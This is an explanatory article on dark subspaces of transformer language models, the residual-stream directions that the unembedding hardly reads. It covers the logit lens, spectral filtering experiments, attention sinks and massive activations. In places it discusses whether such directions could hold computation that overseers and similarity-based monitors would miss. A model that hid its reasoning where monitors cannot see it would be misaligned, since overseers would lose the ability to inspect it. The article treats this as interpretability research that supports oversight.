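# Dark subspaces in the transformer residual stream: what weakly read directions do and whether they could hide computation

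## The residual stream and the directions the output hardly reads

The dark subspace of a language model is the part of its internal state to which its final matrix is least sensitive. Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that hold one long list of numbers for each piece of text they have processed. The final matrix turns the newest list into a prediction of the next piece of text. Some patterns in the numbers affect that prediction strongly, and others hardly change it. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, named the weak patterns after dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. These patterns interest researchers because they can hold information that affects what a model does later but barely shows up in the most common method of inspecting a half-finished prediction. The dark subspace is therefore an obvious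 place to look for computation that an overseer would miss.

### From text to a prediction

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, the family of Meta models that Cancedda studied, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. The width is 4,096 for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 5,120 for the one with 13 billion and 8,192 for the one with 70 billion.

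The vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. An attention block contains several heads, and each head copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. A feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. Neither overwrites anything. For models built like Llama, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

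h_next = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

where h is the residual vector and F is the attention or feed-forward block.

In the usual picture, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the residual stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A block "reads" by multiplying the stream's vector by a weight matrix, which picks up the vector's components along certain directions (fixed mixtures of the d coordinates) and drops the rest. It "writes" by adding a vector to the stream, and what it adds stays there until another block writes its negative. A head typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so in a model with thousands of dimensions two heads can easily write to directions that do not overlap.

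RMSNorm, the step inside the formula, rescales the vector to a standard size before a block reads it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper version of an older normalisation:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = g ⊙ √d · h/‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, g is a learned vector of d gains, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The result depends on the direction of h but not its length. RMSNorm always feeds straight into a weight matrix, so we can simplify the analysis by multiplying the gains into that matrix.

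After the last block the model applies RMSNorm once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a row with the vector gives that token's score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

p_t = exp(l_t) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The model applies W_U only at the end, but a researcher can apply it earlier. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens. It applies the unembedding to the residual vector after an intermediate layer to see which tokens score highest. The results often make sense. On the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at an intermediate layer and the correct "oregressive" later. nostalgebraist explained that each block adds a modest update to a shared vector, so the coordinate system in the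 middle of the network is roughly the same as at the end. nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

### Sorting directions by how strongly the unembedding reads them

Much of what the lens leaves out has an exact description. The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into three pieces:

W_U = UΣV^T

The columns of V, written v₁ to v_d, are perpendicular directions of length one in the residual stream. The columns of U, written u₁ to u_d, are perpendicular patterns of length one over the vocabulary. Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, none of them negative. When W_U multiplies a vector, V^T measures how much of the vector lies along each v_i, Σ multiplies that amount by σ_i, and U spreads the product over the tokens in the pattern u_i:

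logits = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + … + σ_d(v_d·h)u_d

So σ_i measures how far the logits move in total when the vector moves one unit along v_i. The patterns with large singular values are sometimes easy to interpret. Miyashita (2026) found in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* that one of them in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B groups words such as INTERNAL, VALID and REQUIRED.

How fast the singular values fall depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita measured 135.43 for the largest and 22.88 for the next, after which the values level off. Cancedda found a similar pattern in Llama 2 13B, with one large value followed by a long tail that drops only at the very end. These results are somewhat at odds with Elhage and colleagues' report that, in wide models, embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions and leave most of them free. The share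 of the stream that is nearly unread also seems to vary between models.

Cancedda sorted the directions into twenty equal bands and called the last band dark. The dark subspace is therefore the space that the 5% of right singular vectors (the columns of V) with the smallest singular values span. That makes 205 directions in a model of width 4,096 and 256 in one of width 5,120. If V_dark is the matrix of those columns, the projection P_dark = V_dark V_dark^T extracts the dark component of any residual vector, and the vector splits cleanly in two:

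h = h_visible + h_dark, with h_dark = P_dark h

The 5% figure is a convention and doesn't follow from the algebra. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, repeated some of their experiments with 32, 64 and 128 directions instead of 205. The effects shrank with the number of directions, with no sign of a natural boundary.

A large component of the residual vector can have little effect on the logits. Suppose W_U has three singular values, 10, 3 and 0.01, and the residual vector has coordinates 1, 2 and 50 along the corresponding directions. The three components then contribute logit vectors of length 10, 6 and 0.5, so the largest component has the smallest effect.

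| Direction | Singular value | Coordinate | Squared coordinate | Length added to logits | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| v₂ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| v₃ | 0.01 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 2,505 | | 136.25 |

The third coordinate holds 99.8% of the vector's squared length but supplies only about 0.2% of the squared length of the logits. Rescaling the whole vector would change neither share. Someone applying the logit lens here would learn about v₁ and v₂ but almost nothing about the third coordinate.

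Real models show the same gap, though it is less extreme. Kuleshova and colleagues measured final-layer vectors on 100 passages from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dark component accounted for 58% of the vector's length and 25% of the length of the logits. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77% and 11%. In squared length, the measure used in the toy case, these shares are roughly 34% and 6% for Llama, and 59% and 1% for Qwen. A vector pointing in a random direction would have only about 22% of its length in the dark subspace, so both models have far more there than expected by chance.

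### Why a singular value is an imperfect guide

A large singular value does not guarantee that a direction matters to the output. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens whose rows in W_U are (10, 1) and (10, −1), the first coordinate has a singular value of about 14.1 and the second about 1.4. Moving along the first coordinate changes both logits equally, so the probabilities depend only on the second.

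*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) starts from the known fact that the rows of W_U in trained models share a common offset from the origin. The average logit is the dot product of the average row and the residual vector. Subtracting the average row from every row lowers every logit by this same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The interpretability library TransformerLens does this subtraction by default, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes. Cancedda's definition does not include it, so "the bottom 5%" can mean slightly different subspaces in different papers. Cancedda also found that the one very large singular value in Llama 2 tracks token frequency, which differs between tokens, so it is not purely a common shift.

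Small singular values can also be misleading, which matters more for hidden computation, because a direction that barely moves the logits can still affect the prediction. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the", and the model gives "cup" and "glass" about equal probability. A tiny push that raises one logit and lowers the other determines which word is more likely. The same push applied to two absurd candidates changes the logits by the same amount but has almost no effect on the prediction. This is because the size of a logit change counts all tokens equally, while the prediction depends mainly on the few plausible ones.

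*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice, using ten open-weight models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu centred W_U, multiplied the gains into it, and took the bottom 5% of singular directions. Xu then replaced each final vector's component along those directions with its average over other documents, and compared the result with random changes of the same length. The replacements necessarily moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed both the predicted probabilities and the loss on the true next token several times as much. Xu attributes this to the smallest singular directions carrying a large share of the difference between the model's top two tokens.

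The effect is uneven across documents. The bottom band changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Still, these changes occur at the last step, where no later block can amplify them, so weakly read directions can affect the output without amplification. The 0.2% in the toy case measures logit length, which is not the same as influence over the choice.

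Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, offer a hint about what the dark directions distinguish. They built an artificial residual vector whose logits match the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text, then deleted one singular direction at a time. The logits of the 100 most frequent tokens moved most when the deleted direction was among the strongest or the weakest. However, their construction divides by each singular value and W_U then multiplies by it again, so the singular values cancel. The test therefore shows that dark directions have patterns over common tokens, but not how much of a real residual vector lies along them.

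### Three things "dark" can mean

So far, "dark" has described how a direction relates to one matrix. A dark direction can still affect the model's computation, and researchers may understand what it does.

A direction is inert if changing the residual vector along it alters nothing downstream, at the current token or at any later one. A dark direction need not be inert, as we can see by adding two blocks to the toy case. Block A writes 50 units along v₃, the direction with singular value 0.01. If the model stopped there, the logits would move by 0.5. A later block, B, reads the coordinate along v₃, multiplies it by 0.1, and writes the resulting 5 units along v₁. The singular value of v₁ is 10, so the logits move by a further 50, a hundred times the direct effect. RMSNorm would rescale block B's input, which would change these numbers but not the conclusion.

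Elhage and colleagues call the link between two such blocks "virtual weights". These are the product of the earlier block's output weights and the later block's input weights, and they connect the two blocks directly, however many layers lie between them. The product does not include W_U. If block B is an attention head, it can read v₃ at one token and write v₁ at another, so the visible result may appear several words after the dark component that caused it.

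Trained models do pass messages like this. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that early layers in two language models write features into small subspaces that later layers read. One of these subspaces, in GPT-2, has only three dimensions. These subspaces are not necessarily dark, but Cancedda inspected the weights of Llama 2 and found attention heads and feed-forward blocks whose outputs point largely into the dark subspace, so a model could use such components to write messages there.

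In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) examined eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda separated a narrow region, built around the unembedding row of the token each model was about to predict, from everything else. On prompts with one-word answers, the narrow region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions. The thousands of remaining directions each aligned only weakly with the readout, yet when Guda disturbed these directions, the models could not generate properly. We therefore can't infer that directions are idle just because the output hardly reads them. The result does not settle what the dark subspace in particular does, because the remainder is far larger than the bottom 5% and is defined partly by how much activations vary between prompts.

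A single decomposition of a fixed matrix shows whether a direction is dark. Showing that a direction is inert is much harder, because someone has to change the activation along it while the model runs and check every downstream effect. Even if nothing changes on one set of prompts, the direction may still have an effect on others.

There are also directions that current tools cannot interpret, though better tools could change this. A sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, may give a readable account of a dark component that the logit lens cannot interpret. So may the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads an activation by its average effect on the tokens a model may produce now or later. Cancedda has already traced much of the dark signal in Llama 2 to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless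 of their content.

Strongly read directions can also be hard to interpret. Miyashita looked at the 30 directions that W_U reads most strongly in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that most of them group tokens from unrelated languages and subjects. These directions are not dark in Cancedda's sense, yet they remain unexplained. A dark component could hide computation only if it is not inert, and only for as long as no available tool can read it.

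## Filtering the spectrum: the first tests of what dark signals do

Cancedda guessed that a language model might use the dark subspace to keep track of properties of the whole text, such as its topic, over long stretches. Information stored along strongly read directions also shifts the prediction of the next token, even when it isn't relevant yet. A model could avoid this interference by storing the information in the dark subspace, where later layers can read it but W_U hardly does.

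The weights of Llama 2 fitted this guess, since some attention heads and feed-forward blocks can write largely into the dark subspace. But those heads and blocks might instead be useless, and training might have steered their output to where it does the least harm. If so, their dark signals are noise, and deleting them from a running model should leave its predictions about as good as before. To test this, Cancedda deleted parts of the spectrum and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL), an average penalty that is lower when the model gives the true next token a higher probability.

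### Three filters

The filters use the twenty bands of the unembedding, from band 1 (most strongly read) to band 20 (dark), each with 256 directions in the 13B model. Cancedda also sorted the directions of the embedding table, which supplies each token's first vector, into twenty separate bands. A direction can be dark for one matrix but not the other.

Each filter has a setting k that determines how much it removes:

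| Filter | What it keeps | Effect in the 13B model with k = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_k | Bands 1 to k of one matrix | Removes 1,536 directions, including the dark band |
| Ψ_k | Everything except what is weakly read by both matrices | Removes only what survives projection onto both matrices' bands 15 to 20 |
| Ω_k | Bands 1 to k, plus band 20 | Removes 1,280 directions and leaves the dark band alone |

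Ψ is the least obvious of these. If D_e and D_u are the projections onto bands k+1 to 20 of the embedding and the unembedding, then

Ψ_k h = h − D_u D_e h

The filter Ψ projects the residual vector h onto the weak bands of the embedding, projects that vector onto the weak bands of the unembedding, and subtracts the result from h. If the two sets of weak directions were perpendicular, the result would be zero and Ψ would leave h unchanged. Ψ therefore generally removes less than Φ at the same setting.

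The test data were 405 English prompts (13,268 tokens, or about 33 per prompt) from CCNet, a collection of cleaned web text. Cancedda applied each filter either to the output of a single feed-forward block or to the whole residual stream after a single layer. Removing any large set of directions does some damage, so for comparison Cancedda also removed the same number of directions from a random basis.

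### A large dark vector at the first token

The feed-forward blocks in layers 0 and 3 of the 13B model, counting from zero, mattered far more than the others. When Cancedda filtered the output of the layer 3 block, NLL stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through. Ψ also did more damage than random removal throughout, so the dark output of this block, at least, has some use.

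The layer 0 block behaved differently. Its weights allow it to write strongly into the dark subspace of the unembedding, yet NLL recovered steadily once the filter kept about 40% of the unembedding's directions, long before the filter restored the dark band. Most of what the block contributes therefore lies outside the dark subspace. Its weights alone could not establish this because they show only where the block can write. Testing which of its output matters requires an intervention.

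To see what layer 3 was writing, Cancedda followed the residual stream at the BOS token, the beginning-of-sequence token that Llama 2 places before every prompt. The layer's feed-forward block adds a very large vector there, almost wholly in the dark subspace. This is a massive activation, an extreme value in a few coordinates. The vector stays in place until the last few layers, where attention and feed-forward blocks erase it and write a prediction of the text's first token. If they didn't erase it, RMSNorm would shrink that prediction to almost nothing, because it rescales the whole residual stream vector by its length.

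The other two models do something similar at different depths. In the 7B model, the block in layer 1 writes the vector. In the 70B model, the blocks in layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps, and the result is dark to the unembedding but not to the embedding.

The BOS token is also the main attention sink in these models. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to some token. In Llama 2, heads copy very little from BOS, so attending to it does little harm. The large dark vector appears to mark BOS as the token to attend to in such cases.

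### Swapping dark components instead of deleting them

Deletion removes dark components from every token, so it cannot show whether the damage comes from BOS or from the other tokens. It also distorts BOS especially strongly, because RMSNorm rescales the small remainder to full size once the dark vector is gone. Every head that attends to BOS then reads a signal that was almost absent before.

Cancedda therefore ran a second experiment that swapped the filtered components between prompts. Suppose one prompt is "The river rose" and another is "My sister paints". The swap gives "sister" the dark component of "river" and does the same at the other positions, while the visible components stay in place. No text precedes BOS, so its vector at a given layer is the same in every prompt and swapping its dark component has no effect. Every other token receives a realistic dark component from a different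 text.

With deletion, NLL had fallen sharply once the filter let the dark band through. This fall disappeared with swapping, so giving ordinary tokens the wrong dark components did comparatively little harm. The fall came back when Cancedda filtered only the BOS token. Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace mainly serves to make attention sinks possible, and that the results did not support the original guess about long-range information.

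The evidence for the sink is strong, but the evidence against the guess is much weaker. A prompt of about 33 tokens contains little long-range information to lose. The swap also preserves whatever dark components at the same position have in common, so it tests only the content that differs between prompts. Average NLL is also a coarse measure, because most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on any given ability. Kuleshova and colleagues later repeated the swap in newer models, again leaving BOS untouched, and found that it could badly damage copying from earlier text while average NLL stayed close to normal.

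Attention sinks don't explain all of the damage. Xu pointed out that in Cancedda's results, removing the dark band after the final layers raises NLL more than removing a random subspace of the same size. No attention heads follow the last layer, so the dark component there must affect the output directly, as Xu also found in experiments on other models.

A weakness of the random control is that it matches the number of directions removed but not how much of the vector lies along them. Xu measured the variance of residual vectors near the end of ten other models and found that the bottom band held 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share. Removing that band therefore changes the vector more than removing random directions does, which may explain some of the extra damage. However, the extra damage remained when Xu compared changes of equal length. The weakness matters less for Cancedda's swap,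 because a larger change would have made damage easier to find.

### Keeping the sink and dropping other directions

If the dark band mainly supports the sink, removing other weak directions should do little harm as long as that band is kept. Cancedda tested this by applying the Ω filter after layer 12 of the 13B model with k = 14, which removes bands 15 to 19, a quarter of all directions. NLL rose from 2.47 to 2.74.

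That is a modest loss for so large a cut, but it isn't negligible. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the true next token falls from about 8.5% to 6.5%. Cancedda found similar patterns in the 7B and 70B models, and in the 13B model on 117 samples of code.

The filters also had visible effects on generated text. Cancedda gave the 13B model a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska and filtered the stream after layer 3, with each filter set to suppress 10% of directions:

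- With Ψ, the model produced strings of single letters and numbers.
- With random removal, it repeated a question about the most beautiful thing that has ever been.
- With Ω, it wrote a fluent passage about the size and strength of grizzly bears.

Layer 3 is unusually fragile, and random removal did much less harm when Cancedda moved the filter one layer later. But applying Ψ still produced nonsense at layer 10 and beyond. The output often became repetitive, which Cancedda suggested might happen because heads that can no longer attend to BOS copy too much from other tokens.

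The result suggests that the residual stream has spare capacity in some layers, and Cancedda proposed using this spare capacity to compress models. It is less clear that the removed directions were unused. The filter acted after only one layer, so later blocks could write to the same directions again, and the test still measured average NLL on short texts.

### Dark vectors at other tokens

BOS is not the only token that attracts attention. In Llama 2's attention patterns, a few other tokens in a text often receive a large share from almost everything that follows. Cancedda suspected that these were additional sinks and defined a measure of how dark their vectors are, the U-dark ratio:

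U-dark ratio = ‖P_dark h‖ / ‖h − P_dark h‖

The ratio is the length of the dark component divided by the length of the rest of the vector. A vector that favours no direction has about 5% of its squared length in the dark subspace and 95% outside it, so its ratio is √(0.05/0.95), or about 0.23. A ratio of 1 means that the dark 5% of directions hold half of the squared length.

Kuleshova and colleagues report the dark share of total length, which is easy to confuse with the ratio. The table converts between the two, treating each average as if it described a single vector.

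| Residual vectors | Dark share of length | Dark share of squared length | U-dark ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 22% | 5% | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B, average over tokens | below 60% | below 36% | below 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, final layer | 58% | 34% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B, final layer | 77% | 59% | 1.21 |

Cancedda then looked for tokens that consistently receive high attention, using thresholds chosen by hand and excluding BOS. In the 13B model, 12,236 of 404,748 token-layer pairs qualified, or about 3%. From about layer 13, the U-dark ratio of these tokens grew considerably, while the average over all tokens stayed below 0.75.

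It is harder to say whether they are sinks, and the two versions of the paper differ on this. In the February 2024 preprint, Cancedda compared their residual vectors with the one at BOS and found a cosine similarity close to zero, no higher than for other tokens. They are dark but point in a different direction from BOS, and the preprint left open whether they are sinks.

In the version published that August, Cancedda replaced this comparison with one based on keys. A key is a short vector that a head computes from a token's residual vector, and it helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token. The keys of the heavily attended tokens had much larger dot products with the BOS key than other tokens' keys did. Cancedda now judged that these tokens probably do act as additional sinks.

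Both findings can be true. Suppose a head computes its key by adding two coordinates of the residual vector. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both give a key of 1, so the head treats them alike. A real head compresses thousands of coordinates into 128, so many different vectors can produce similar keys.

Still, similar keys would only explain why these tokens attract attention. A token is a harmless sink only if heads copy little from it, and Cancedda measured this for BOS but not for the heavily attended tokens. A dark vector that many later tokens attend to could be a harmless sink, but it could also pass them information used in hidden computation, and we can't tell which from the keys alone. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found additional sinks in the middle layers of Qwen-family models, but they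 searched for vectors almost parallel to BOS, so their result does not explain Cancedda's tokens.

### Whether newer models have the same spectrum

All of these experiments used Llama 2 before instruction tuning. Cancedda noted that other models might build sinks differently or not need them at all. "The bottom 5%" might also pick out a different kind of direction in those models.

The singular values of the unembedding matrix W_U drop much more sharply at the dark end of the spectrum in GPT-2 Small than in Llama 2. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Small's values fall almost to zero at around the 755th of 768, leaving about a dozen directions that W_U barely reads. Cancedda's 5% rule would select 38 directions in this model, mixing those dozen with others that W_U still reads.

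The training method may explain part of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small research model, that differed only in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off values during training. The version trained with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. They suggested that dropout leads a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions of the unembedding little used.

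Xu found no such edge in the standard Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3, where the largest singular value in the bottom band is within 0.3% of the next one above it. The average squared singular value in the band is 0.31 to 0.41 of the average over all directions, so a typical dark direction moves the logits more than half as far as a typical direction does. For most of these directions, "dim" would be more accurate than "dark". Xu's figures are for the centred unembedding, so they are not exactly comparable to Cancedda's.

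The strongly read end of the spectrum varies more across models. Miyashita found that the largest singular value is 5.9 times the second in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and only 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita reported only the top twenty values, so these figures don't cover the dark end of those models' spectra.

Xu also found that a few of Qwen3's dark directions have singular values close to zero, two in the 8B model and three in the 1.7B model. They come from coordinates that the final RMSNorm multiplies by almost zero. In the 8B model, these two directions, out of 205 in the band, accounted for 43% of the squared length of the band's variation from its average. Much of the band's variation between texts therefore lies in directions that the output can barely read. Earlier blocks apply their own RMSNorm gains, so they may still be able to read the same coordinates.

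## Rogue dimensions and massive activations: how a few coordinates come to dominate

Most singular directions of the unembedding mix thousands of coordinates, but the nearly unread directions in Qwen3 come from single coordinates. Researchers had been trying to explain single coordinates with enormous values for years before anyone sorted directions by singular value. Some of these coordinates are large at almost every token, while others are large only at a few, such as the first. The unembedding reads some of them strongly and others hardly at all. Researchers call them rogue dimensions, outlier dimensions or massive activations, and sometimes treat them all as the same phenomenon despite these differences.

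### How one coordinate can decide which tokens look alike

The usual measure of how alike two vectors u and v are is cosine similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it can be split into each coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to explain why almost any two words, even unrelated ones, had a high cosine similarity in the later layers of early transformers. They averaged the terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models whose vectors had 768 coordinates. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the average similarity. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate supplied at least 99% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates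 supplied 97%. Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates rogue dimensions.

In XLNet's last layer, the rogue coordinate averages 180, while the others have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose two tokens both have exactly 180 in the rogue coordinate and are unrelated in the other 767. The rogue coordinate contributes 32,400 to each squared length and the others contribute about 455 in total, so the cosine similarity is about 32,400/32,855, or 0.986, which makes the tokens look almost identical.

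A constant offset like this would raise every similarity without changing how the pairs rank. But the rogue coordinates also vary between tokens, and this variation controls the ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. The other coordinates still held useful information. Rescaling every coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one made the similarities agree better with human judgements of word meaning in almost every layer.

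The problem persists in some newer models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen text embedding models and found nine in which one coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the variance. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of the variance in one coordinate and an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random sentences. Most of the models fine-tuned for comparing texts spread their variance well across coordinates.

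Dominant coordinates matter for oversight because a monitor might compare a model's internal states by cosine similarity and flag the unusual ones. If one coordinate dominates, two states can differ in all the others and still look the same. This weakness of cosine similarity would hide differences in strongly read directions as easily as in dark ones.

### Whether the large coordinates matter to the output

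Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions had almost no effect. In BERT, the size of the dimensions matched their influence more closely.

The test removed a coordinate by zeroing the learned parameters that normalisation applies to it, but normalisation applies these only after computing the length of the whole vector. The rogue coordinate therefore still shrank all the others. This limitation matters for hidden computation, because a coordinate can pass the test and still influence the output through that shrinkage. Passing also does not show that a coordinate is dark, since one that raised every logit equally would pass too.

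*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found a few outlier weights in BERT's normalisation layers that emerge around the time the training loss starts to fall sharply. Zeroing these weights after fine-tuning hurt performance significantly, but zeroing them before fine-tuning did much less harm, so the model could largely learn to do without them.

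*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) linked the outliers to how often tokens occur in the training data. In BERT and RoBERTa, the outlier parameters changed the geometry of the hidden states in proportion to token frequency, especially in earlier layers. In 2021, Luo and colleagues had attributed the outliers to the vectors that mark each token's position. A RoBERTa model they trained without these vectors had no outliers, though it also predicted text much worse. Puccetti and colleagues found two outlier coordinates in each model. Removing one does the most damage in layers 4 to 6, while removing the other does the most in layers 10 and 11, so a single cause may not explain both.

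The link to frequency is clearer in newer models. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers.

Pythia-12B had 36 outlier coordinates out of 5,120. Zeroing them cut its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 and zeroed everything else, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The outlier coordinates raise the logits of common words in every context, so the other coordinates have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits. For example, the outlier coordinates favour "the"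 even where Pythia correctly predicts "States".

Five of the eight models worked this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier coordinates' contributions to the logits of the words they favour summed to almost zero, and zeroing those coordinates lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

### Which of them are dark

A coordinate's size does not determine how strongly the unembedding reads it. With the final RMSNorm gains multiplied into W_U, changing coordinate k by one unit moves the logits by the length of column k of that matrix. The share of coordinate k that lies in the dark subspace is the sum of v_ik² over the dark directions v_i, where v_ik is the k-th entry of v_i.

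A massive activation is large at only a few tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that Sun's team required a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Sun's team found these values in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops, and the values barely changed with the input text. Models with explicit bias parameters did not develop them, so the team argued that the values act as a constant bias on attention. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so the absolute threshold does not apply to them.

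The two patterns can occur in the same model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens in the first position had a cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with averages of 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. In hindsight this looks like a massive activation at the first token. But Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer of the models they studied, where outlier coordinates are most common.

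| Pattern | Where it is large | How the unembedding treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet | Most tokens | Removing them in the last layer has little effect, but this does not place them in the bottom 5% |
| Last-layer outliers in five newer models | Most tokens | Reads them strongly, which favours common words |
| Massive activation at BOS in Llama 2 | One token, mainly in the middle layers | Hardly reads it: this is Cancedda's dark vector |

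Of these, only the massive activation is known to be dark, and the evidence comes from one model family. Spikes in other models could be visible to W_U without doing much harm, because the last layers usually remove a spike before the model applies W_U.

### How a massive activation forms

Shangwen Sun and colleagues, a separate team, traced how these spikes form in Llama and Qwen models. The spikes start in one or two early blocks, which the researchers call step-up blocks. In Llama 2 13B, the step-up block is block 8 of 80, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. This is the feed-forward block of the fourth layer. Cancedda, who counts layers from zero and so calls this layer 3, found that the same block writes a large dark vector.

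A feed-forward block in these models computes

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where x is the normalised residual vector. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. At the tokens that spike, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so we can drop it. If a_i and b_i are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and c_ki are the entries of W_down, then output coordinate k is

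F(x)_k ≈ Σ_i c_ki (a_i·x)(b_i·x) = x^T S_k x

for some symmetric matrix S_k. The input appears twice in every term, so the output is quadratic: if the input's component along the relevant directions doubles, the output quadruples.

For most coordinates, S_k has no outstanding eigenvalue. For the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest. In the weights, this comes from a few hidden units whose rows a_i and b_i point almost the same way and whose entries in W_down are unusually large. If s is the matching eigenvector, of length one, then

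F(x)_k ≈ λ(s·x)²

RMSNorm gives x a length of √d, with the gains again multiplied into the weights. If θ is the angle between s and x, then s·x = √d cos θ, and therefore

F(x)_k ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

The last line of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* gives λ√d cos θ, which appears to be a slip because it drops the square in the line before. With λ = 0.5, d = 4,096 and perfect alignment, the correct formula gives 2,048 and the printed one gives 32.

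The factor d explains why so few tokens spike. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the block writes about λ, or 0.5 in this example. At cos θ = 0.5 it writes 512. Only tokens that point unusually close to the trigger direction s get a massive value. In the approximation, s and −s produce the same output, but in the full block SiLU suppresses negative inputs.

Sun and colleagues report that all the spiking coordinates in Llama 2 7B have nearly the same trigger direction. This would explain why they spike together and in fixed proportions, since d cos²θ is then the same for all of them and only λ differs. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, dispute that the directions are shared. In a Llama-style model with 1.28 billion parameters, the trigger directions of massive coordinates had a typical cosine similarity of 0.53, not much above the 0.46 for other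 coordinates. However, they averaged this figure over all layers, while Sun and colleagues looked at the blocks where spikes begin. If the massive coordinates share a direction in only one or two blocks, the average could hide it.

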